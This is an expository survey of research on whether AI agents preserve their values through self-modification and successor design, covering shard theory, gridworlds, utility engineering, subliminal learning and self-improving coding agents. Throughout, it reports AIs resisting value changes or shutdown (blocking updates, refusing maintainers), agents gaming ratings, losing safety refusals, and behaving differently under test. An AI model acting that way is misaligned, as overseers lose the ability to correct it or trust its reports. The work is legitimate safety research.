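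The AI first learns general concepts, including "diamond", by predicting large amounts of data and imitating people. Engineers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. This produces a simple tendency to approach nearby diamonds. The AI then moves on to harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, that each end with a diamond. Engineers also offer it gambles, for example penalizing it if it takes two certain diamonds and rewarding it if it takes an even chance of five. These gambles make it more sensitive to the expected number of diamonds. The tendency becomes active in more and more situations, alongside weaker shards (learned tendencies) for power, reward, games and human approval.

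Once the AI understands its own training, it can judge its successors, which include the versions of itself that further training would produce. It avoids any update that it expects to make it care less about diamonds, for the reason that Omohundro and Bostrom give. Turner lists three dangers that it faces:

- Further training may weaken the diamond shard.
- A new context may activate the power shard more strongly than training did.
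- One group of shards may suddenly push through a self-modification that favours it, which Turner calls an "internal coup".

The AI guards against these by limiting how strongly each shard can activate and by setting tripwires that restore a saved earlier version of itself if its values drift. It can also block an update by temporarily setting its own learning rate to zero.

Some conflicts between its shards remain. For example, the AI might go to look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 others far away. Acquiring the distant diamonds first and then looking at the near one would serve both tendencies. The AI therefore modifies itself to remove such conflicts, in what Turner calls a values handshake. The result is a stable utility function that is active in every context. In his story, the AI's contextual dispositions choose this utility function at the end of the process.

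The road machine's figures show why a handshake can succeed when weights shift. Suppose engineers offer it a compromise successor that scores 7 for houses and 7.5 for road. Both scores are above the present system's 6, so the machine prefers the compromise to the present system in every context. But if the weight on road is above two-thirds when the machine decides, it prefers the successor that scores 2 for houses and 10 for road, so a shard that dominates at that moment has little reason to compromise.

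Soares replied in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). He argued that training always focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot, and that training that required real thought would also reinforce other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also expected the AI to pick up many goals that only resemble the intended one, such as pursuing glittering things or stones cut in a certain style.

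Soares's third objection bears most directly on successors. He argued that what shards become under reflection depends very sensitively on how the agent resolves conflicts between them. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this might decide to care about people out of sight, or might decide that the reluctance to kill at close range was a quirk. The strength of a feeling doesn't settle such cases, because a faint unease about mocking one's opponents may outlast a strong enjoyment of it. Soares saw no argument that the AI would end up valuing diamonds after reflection.

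Turner answered that the account of how the AI avoids drift contains the argument. An AI that decides mainly by whether a plan leads to diamonds will reject a utility function that doesn't lead to them. He agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly and that reflection might go wrong. But he thought shards disappear in ways researchers can understand, for example when they conflict directly with other strong shards. A shard that merely competes for resources could gain from a trade. If some comets are better for making diamonds and others for making staples, a diamond shard and a staple shard could divide them.

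His answer assumes that the diamond shard is strong when the AI chooses its utility function. Another participant doubted that strength in ordinary tasks would carry over to that choice. On this view, reflection mostly preserves the few shards most closely tied to reflective thinking, such as a drive to do science or seek power. For example, a person who feels an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it need not believe that eating ice cream is fundamentally good, and on reflection may treat the urge as an obstacle to plan around. A third participant suggested treating self-reflection as another context in which engineers could reward the AI for favouring diamonds. The result would then depend on how strongly training in mazes makes the diamond shard activate while the AI is thinking about itself.

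The answer seems to depend mainly on how much weight the dispositions have when the agent compares designs for a successor. Even if the road machine has always steered round houses, it will choose the design that scores 2 and 10 if its house disposition has a weight of zero in that comparison. Nobody could predict this from its record on the road, because comparing designs is a context that may hardly have occurred in training.

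The participants also argued about human children. One pointed out that reflection doesn't usually stop people from wanting children, even though evolution gave people a collection of drives rather than one overriding wish to reproduce. Another replied that birth rates tend to fall as education and income rise, and that a birth rate below replacement eventually leads to no descendants. Both sides have some support, since people's care for the children they have seems robust, but having many descendants, which is what evolution selected for, has given way to other aims.

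### When values become simpler

A handshake keeps the old values and arranges a trade between them, whereas the process described in Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) replaces them. Ngo defines value systematization as learning to represent previous values as examples or special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. Utilitarianism is his clearest human example. People who adopt it often start with ordinary moral intuitions and come to see most of them as consequences of the single aim of increasing welfare.

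According to Ngo, the process balances simplicity against conservatism, his term for preserving existing values and goals. Utilitarians give simplicity much more weight than most people do and accept some conclusions that others find repugnant. He notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, so an AI might leave many of its values as they are.

More than one simple value can fit the same history. Ngo suggests that an AI that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards all agents, whereas one that values curiosity and access to tools might come to value gaining power over the world. The road machine could likewise come to see sparing houses and lengthening roads as cases of "helping people who live near the coast" or, if going round a house has always been quicker than clearing it, as cases of "avoiding anything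 that slows construction". The two values recommend the same route until a faster bulldozer makes clearing a house quicker than going round it.

Conservatism works like the standard in the two-disposition example, because the agent uses its present values to judge the proposed replacement. Ngo uses it to question the prediction that an AI would fill the universe with molecular squiggles, because earlier versions of the AI would find that goal alien. It also needn't be the simplest goal, since a superintelligence would still think in large-scale concepts, and "power" or "human flourishing" might be simple enough in those terms.

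However, each version compares the next one with itself, not with the original. If every version disagrees with the one before it on at most 2 per cent of choices, the fiftieth successor could disagree with the original on all of them. Goals in the 2013 proof accumulate barnacles in a similar way, but every later goal still implies G. Dispositions have no such guarantee unless the judgment also uses some record of the original.

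Systematization can also happen without a decision. Ngo expects that it might happen through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps during training, or through the AI's own reasoning about which new values would best unify its old ones. In the first case, the training process changes the dispositions without their judging the change, and conservatism comes mainly from the small size of each step. Training can also make values narrower. An AI that values resources in general might end up valuing only money if money is the only resource it meets in later training.

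### Copying weights and designing a new mind

An agent with distributed values can easily build a successor that shares them by copying its own weights. To check the copy, it only has to compare two files. It doesn't need to state its goal or even know it, because the copy has every tendency of the original, including those neither could describe. An exact copy does the same thing as the original when given the same inputs, memory and any random numbers it uses.

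The copy may still act differently in a different place, because copying preserves the disposition but doesn't settle how it applies there. Turner asks what happens to an AI's wish to be near diamonds when the AI, which thought it was a robot, learns that it is running on a server farm, where "near" has no obvious meaning.

An exact copy is no improvement on the original, but an agent that makes small changes can use the original as a standard for judging the result. Turner points out that his diamond AI would have advantages over people, who try to build minds with a totally different architecture and can't fully inspect even their own values. The AI could read and edit its own weights, keep backups, test a changed copy in a closed environment and reject any update whose effects it couldn't understand. Its successor would still be a modified version of its own thinking.

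A capable AI would be in much the same position if it wanted a successor with a new architecture. Its old weights would mean nothing in the new design, so it would need another way to test whether the successor shared its values. If it had a goal sentence or a stored utility function, it could copy that into the new design, but it would still have to check that the successor acted on it. If its values were distributed, it could try to write them down, though it might get them wrong. It could also train the new network on its own outputs, or compare the two systems' choices.

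Comparing choices gives only limited assurance. If the two systems make the same choice in 1,000 situations drawn at random from the machine's ordinary work, the machine can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree in less than about 0.3 per cent of such situations. But the test doesn't show how the new system would choose its own successor unless the sample included such choices.

The machine could avoid testing for sameness by forecasting what the new system would build and using its dispositions to judge the result. That might be enough for a simple successor, but if the machine can't foresee the successor's acts, the Vingean principle applies again, and the machine needs some general reason to trust the successor's choices. A copy provides that reason because it works in the same way as the parent. A readable goal would help most with a redesigned successor, which doesn't provide that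 reason.

### When an update changes the judge

In the cases so far, an agent's dispositions stay fixed while it uses them to judge a successor. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, a preprint under review, Perrier (2026) considers systems that can also change the tests they use to recognize themselves.

Perrier represents three parts of such a system as mathematical operations on its state. U is the update, D is the set of tests by which the system tells its own features apart, and R is its description of itself. The expression [U, R] stands for UR − RU. It equals zero if the system gets the same result whether it updates itself and then describes the outcome, or describes itself first and then updates the description. The main theorem applies when R is built from D, using only sums, products and other parts that commute with U. In that case:

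[U, R] = A₁[U, D]B₁ + A₂[U, D]B₂ + …

The A's and B's depend on how the self-description uses the tests. Every term contains [U, D], so if the update doesn't commute with the tests, it generally doesn't commute with the self-description either, unless the terms cancel or vanish.

For example, the road machine might report that it spares every house, counting any building with a roof as a house. An update makes it count only buildings with both a roof and a chimney. The updated machine flattens two cottages without chimneys and still reports, correctly by its new definition, that it spares every house. If it compared its old and new reports to check for drift, it would find no difference.

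Perrier concludes that whether a system of this kind counts as the same system over time depends on which part of it someone chooses to hold fixed. But the theorems show only that anything stable under both the updates and the tests has to meet an extra condition, and Perrier acknowledges that this alone doesn't rule out a stable part. For example, if an update changes how the road machine recognizes houses but changes nothing involved in measuring road, the road-measuring part can remain stable under all three operations.

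The theorems also assume that the self-description identifies each feature by explicit contrasts, as the roof test does. Perrier excludes systems whose features are spread across holistic embeddings, which are internal representations that don't correspond to any particular test. Many networks with distributed values may be like that, so the result might not cover them. But the problem with the cottages doesn't depend on the algebra, because any system that uses its current concepts to check its values can miss a change in those concepts.

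Perrier also discusses systems that split into several descendants, where only an outside rule can determine which one continues the original. An agent choosing a successor doesn't need to know which one does. The road machine can check whether each descendant would spare the cottages, but it has to use the old test.

One way to keep the old test is to have an old copy of the machine review every later version. Turner's tripwires work like this, provided no update can alter them or the saved versions they restore. The old copy still counts a cottage without a chimney as a house, and unlike a new version's immediate predecessor, it would notice slow drift over many generations. But it never becomes more capable, so by the hundredth successor it might be judging designs it can't understand, using forecasts the newer machine has prepared.

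## What happens when learned systems are modified or train successors

An agent has to predict what a successor will do in order to judge it. The simplest learning programs don't make such predictions before they act, but they can learn from experience whether a change to themselves helps.

### Whisky and gold

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a small grid in which an agent can damage its own policy. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky, which earns it 5 points. Drinking raises its exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random, from 20 to 90 per cent, so it takes much longer to reach the gold.

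Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, a learning algorithm that was new at the time. Both versions learn Q(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total future reward for taking move *a* in situation *s*. After a move that earns reward *r* and leads to situation *s′*, each version shifts its estimate towards a target, in which γ discounts later reward:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × the largest Q(*s′*, *a′*) over all moves *a′*
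- Sarsa: *r* + γ × Q(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* is the move the agent actually makes next

The Q-learning version drank the whisky, and the Sarsa version learned to walk round it. To illustrate why with invented figures, suppose the path round the flask takes 8 steps, the straight path through it takes 6, and a drunk agent needs 40 on average. Ignoring the discount, walking round is worth 50 − 8 = 42 points and drinking is worth 5 + 50 − 40 = 15. But Q-learning calculates values as if the agent will make the best move at every later step, so its estimate for drinking is 5 + 50 − 6 = 49.

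This error resembles that of Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, which predicts its future as if modifying itself would leave its later choices unchanged. Theorem 3 of Demski and colleagues requires the agent to believe in its own later competence, and the error shows the harm that belief can do when it is false. Both versions of Rainbow chose moves with a learned scoring rule, but they behaved differently because only the Sarsa version's scores took account of the agent's own later mistakes. A Q-learning agent that counted three actual steps before assuming the best move also quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Leike and colleagues left out a third algorithm, A2C, because it has no such exploration rate for the whisky to raise.

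The Sarsa agent learned to protect its policy only because, over a million training steps, it could drink the whisky, do badly and start again sober. An agent that made an irreversible change would have no later episode in which to apply what it learned. The whisky also impairs the agent's skill without changing its reward function, so the task doesn't test whether a learner would protect its goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the grid for agents that receive a written description of it. The description calls the whisky an "item" worth 5 points and omits its effect, so these agents must also learn of the danger from experience.

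### Whether a model has one set of preferences

A language model can answer questions about outcomes it has never experienced, so researchers can look for a preference ordering in its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models many choices between two written outcomes and fitted utilities to the results. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome *x* varies around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and the language model picks *x* over *y* with probability

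Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the language model should pick *x* about 76 per cent of the time. The fit was better for more capable models, which Mazeika and colleagues took as evidence that coherent value systems emerge with scale. They also reported that more capable models were more opposed to having their values changed.

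The fitted numbers are an as-if utility function, and the format of the questions makes one easier to find. The models had to pick one of the two outcomes, so they could not express the kind of preferential gap Thornley describes. If a model always picks whichever outcome comes first, averaging over both orders gives one half, which looks like indifference. Adding a small bonus to one outcome, like the extra 100 metres of road in the earlier example, could distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

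Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' answers to questions about cultural values were highly unstable when the format of the questions changed. If the same is true of other values, the ordering that a questionnaire reveals depends partly on how the questionnaire is written.

### What models choose when offered a change

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, then asked them about changes to themselves. One version of each model learned that it is its weights. Others learned that they are the running process, the family of related models, their objective or their preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues, which they filtered to remove every wish, intention and value judgment. For example, a model might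 learn that a system with a different objective is a different individual, but not that this would be bad.

Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposes to end one of these things without affecting task performance. On average, every version refused more often than the original models when the proposal would end what it identified with. In two further scenarios, the model prepares its successor. It first chooses whether to train the successor as its continuation, put the successor under its own authority or have the successor follow the human operator. It then decides which idea of "I" the successor's training data should favour.

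| What "I" refers to | Rise in refusals to end it | Makes the successor its continuation | Favours its own idea of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | – | 4% | – |
| Weights | 45 points | 11% | 77% |
| Running process | 52 points | 10% | 69% |
| Model family | 27 points | 48% | 88% |
| Objective | 8 points | 44% | 77% |
| Preferences | 24 points | 43% | 67% |

The training did not make the models more resistant to change in general. In 14 of the 20 comparisons that involved something a version did not identify with, the model refused less often than before.

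The training dialogues never specify the objective. The version that identifies with its objective therefore protects "my objective, whatever it is", and it may have no goal sentence G to compare with the replacement. Omohundro and Bostrom's reason for refusing a new objective is that the present goal would fare worse. Hao and Ho's scenarios cannot show that this version refuses for that reason, because it would also refuse if it were only guarding its identity. A test could separate the two reasons by proposing a new objective that would better achieve the old one. An agent with Omohundro's reason should accept it, while an agent that only guards its identity should refuse.

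Another result fits both motives. When the maintainer proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to an identical deployment, the version that identifies with its objective approved 95 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original models. That version approved an unrelated substitute only 52 per cent of the time. An agent that cares only about whether its goal is pursued has no reason to mind which system does so.

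The original models' answers depended heavily on the options. When they could have the successor follow the operator, they chose this 96 per cent of the time. In another scenario, they were the last holders of their preferences, and the options covered only whether the successor would have those preferences and whether it would learn to identify with whatever preferences it had. They passed their preferences on 98 per cent of the time. The two answers are compatible, since a successor can share its parent's preferences and still follow an operator, but either answer alone would be misleading.

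All these results come from answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and Hao and Ho trained the models with a single random seed. No model had access to its own weights or to a real successor. In separate experiments, however, some models have acted during training to keep their existing preferences.

### Values that pass through unrelated data

A parent can also pass on a preference that is never stated in the successor's training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and about 60 per cent of the time afterwards, although the lists contained nothing about animals.

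A theorem in the paper, given here in rough form, helps explain this. Suppose the teacher was produced by adding a small change Δ to the student's starting weights. For an input *x*, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(*x*)Δ, where J(*x*) describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If training penalizes the squared difference, one small step changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of the sum of J(*x*)ᵀJ(*x*)Δ over the inputs. The part of this step that lies along Δ is proportional to the sum of |J(*x*)Δ|², which cannot be negative. The step therefore can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about, and it generally moves them closer.

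The argument depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, it responds differently to changes, and the sum can have either sign. In the experiments, traits generally did not pass between models with different starting weights. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and traced it mostly to the few points in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. They also found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

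A road machine could therefore pass on its tendency to spare houses by training a closely related model on its gravel orders, even if it couldn't state the tendency and had never detected it. It would pass on unwanted tendencies in the same way. The method is least reliable when the successor has a new architecture, which is also when the machine can't simply copy its weights.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

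Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new version, try it in test conversations, and then either adopt it and leave a note for its successor, or declare that it had finished. One set of instructions gave the model no goal. The others told it to make itself happier, or to make itself better by its own definition. Each model had three runs under each set, usually with a limit of 20 versions.

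In every run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared that they had finished, and Opus usually did so within three versions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made that declaration in only one of nine runs. Stroganov extended another GPT-4o run by hand to 101 versions. Whether a run stopped generally depended more on the model than on its instructions. Grok-4 was a partial exception, because it stopped when it had no goal or was seeking happiness, but not when it was trying to improve.

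Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and persisted even in the longest run, although the words for them changed. Because the network beneath the prompt never changed, this apparent tiling is evidence about the trained network and only weak evidence that a written value preserves itself. The same weights wrote every version and judged every test, much as the old copy reviews all later versions of the road machine, and they could restore a value that one version had dropped. Stroganov also measured the values that the prompts express, which may differ from the models' behavior.

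*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes coding agents that try to improve themselves under different written values, such as openness or conservation. When the agents could also rewrite those values at every iteration, the spread between their scores on ALE-Bench, a set of hard programming problems, shrank to about a third. If the written values had tiled, the agents should have kept their different values. The narrowing suggests that many did not, perhaps because the shared network pulled them towards similar values. But the agents may also have kept different values and found equally good solutions.

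The effect of a written value also varied with the agent's network. Agents with the openness statement did better than agents with the conservation statement on Claude Opus or Sonnet, but not on Haiku, a cheaper model. A parent that copies its written values into a successor with a different network can't assume that they will have the same influence.

### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Models in Stroganov's experiment decided for themselves what counted as an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave that role to an external test, which replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit and run code, and repeats three steps:

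1. A fixed outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies records of its own test results, proposes a change to its code and writes it.
3. The outer program tests the new agent on coding tasks. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose among them. Versions of the system without either self-improvement or the archive did worse.

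This system does not face the Löbian obstacle because it does not require proofs. In tiling theory, the parent both designs its successor and decides whether to keep it, but here the outer program makes that decision. The outer program also contains the scoring rule, and the agents cannot change that program, so the search can work even if the agents have no goals of their own.

The ability to edit code does persist down every line of agents, because the archive admits only agents that have it. No agent has to want its successors to have it. A designer could preserve other properties the same way, for example by admitting only road machines that spare houses in a test, but this would work only as well as the test detected the property. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out something important, such as safety, repeated self-improvement could make the problem worse with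 each generation.

The archive also allows for changes that lower scores at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have lost that lineage.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent good at coding tasks is also good at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), instead guides its search with a measure based on an agent and its descendants (its clade). This measure is closer to the original Gödel machine's test, which counts the value of later rewrites.

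Benchmark scores are also noisy. If an agent can solve half of all such tasks, its score has a standard error of about 16 percentage points on the first 10 tasks and about 3.5 points on 200. A rise from 20 to 50 per cent is much too large to be noise, but some of the smaller steps along the way may not have been real improvements.

The language model inside the agents stayed frozen throughout. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first SWE-bench agent scored 19.0 per cent and the best scored 59.5 per cent. So the agents passed on tools and procedures that also work with another network. Any values distributed across the weights came with whichever language model the agent was using, and the experiment did not test whether they would survive a change to those weights.

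### A budget for errors

An agent that tests thousands of changes will eventually accept a bad one by chance. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) tries to limit this risk over an unlimited series of changes. The base model again stays frozen, but the agent can change which short strategy instructions it favours and edit its harness (the prompts, tools and step limits around the model).

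To test a harness edit, the system runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain. It subtracts a penalty for how far the edit shifts the distribution of rewards, and accepts the edit if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss. The bound is *anytime-valid*, so it remains correct however often the system checks the results and whenever it stops testing. The system records each decision in a certificate that people can audit.

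The system also divides a total error probability δ₀ among the tests. The *k*-th confirmation test may use

δₖ = δ₀ / (Z × *k* × log²(*k* + 1)), with Z ≈ 3.39

and these amounts add up to δ₀ however many tests there are. The first test gets about 61 per cent of the budget and the tenth about 0.5 per cent.

In the 2013 dispute about statistical alternatives to proof, one participant asked what would make the risk fall from one rewrite to the next. Here it falls because each later edit has to pass a stricter test. The evidence needed grows roughly with log(1/δₖ), so if δ₀ is 5 per cent, the billionth test would need only about nine times as many tasks as the first to confirm a gain of the same size. For a measured score, this arithmetic is more favourable than Fallenstein's view that most steps in such a long series would need more confidence than experiments could provide.

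The favourable arithmetic applies only to the reward the tests measure, and only if the test tasks represent what the agent will face. Permitted losses can also add up. If each edit is allowed to lower the reward by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, fifty edits could lower it by 0.5. Sengupta conjectures, but does not prove, that the guarantee still holds when the agent proposes its own edits and so influences the data the tests use.

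The gate has had little practical testing. Sengupta ran it alone on 52 SWE-bench tasks, where it accepted no edits. That run solved 36 tasks, while a control run with all the learning mechanisms off solved 29. Since the gate had changed nothing, the difference of 7 seems to show how much single runs vary. The full system, which ran without the gate because the gate took too long, solved 34. Sengupta counts this as a gain of 5 over the control, but that is smaller than the difference of 7 between two runs of essentially the same configuration.

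A simpler check in the same system did reject a plausible change. Many of the agent's edits were failing, apparently because the model had copied formatting marks into them. The system tried stripping the marks from 34 failed edits, but this repaired none of them, so it did not adopt the change.

### Safety losses during self-improvement

A frozen base model does not guarantee stable behaviour. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured what happened to agents' safety as the agents improved at ordinary tasks. One agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, and stored strategies that it had distilled from three rounds of work on SWE-bench. Its weights did not change. Another system automatically searched for a better workflow, the sequence of model calls that produces an answer. Shao and colleagues then asked both for harmful code:

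| | Before | After self-improvement | After a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Stored strategies: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The agent with stored strategies was reminded to treat them as references and decide independently, which recovered part of the loss. The tendency to refuse was still in the weights, but it was less active when the prompt also contained lessons about completing coding tasks. Shard theory would predict this, though other theories could explain it too. The comparison was between an agent with no stored strategies and one with many, so the extra coding text itself may have had an effect in addition to the lessons in it.

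The new workflow produced three answers and combined them. It looked harmless, but the combining step tended to give the most weight to the most detailed answer, which could be the most dangerous one if the request was harmful.

In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent stored its past cases and the ratings it received. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, but then it granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Averaging over many rounds would not have predicted this, because a single case changed how the agent used its memory.

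Shao and colleagues tested models whose weights had been changed by training on coding problems the models set themselves. All of them became less safe, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short course of safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

These losses do not contradict the argument that agents will protect their goals. The update procedures selected for task performance, and no agent had the chance to forecast its later behaviour and reject the change, so the present-goal premise was not tested. Trained tendencies can weaken because the update process doesn't measure them. A stored utility function would not prevent this unless the agent or the update process checked changes against it before accepting them.

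### Successors more capable than their judges

The hardest case in tiling theory is a successor whose actions its parent cannot predict. Hao and Ho's models only read about a more capable successor. In the other experiments with language models, the successor was a copy, a further-trained version of the same network, or the same network with new instructions and tools. None of these experiments tests whether a parent would recognize its values in a successor that works differently and reasons better than its parent.

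Models already help build their successors. Hao and Ho point out that models increasingly generate training data, evaluate checkpoints and steer training runs. This work may produce the kind of successor these experiments leave out.

Greater capability could improve or worsen the results. The agent that drank the whisky would have done better if it had foreseen how drinking would change its behavior, but the same foresight could show an agent that retraining was about to change its goal and give it a reason to resist. A more capable agent might also recognize a benchmark and behave differently while being tested. The billionth certificate could then be statistically valid without providing any evidence of how the agent behaves elsewhere.
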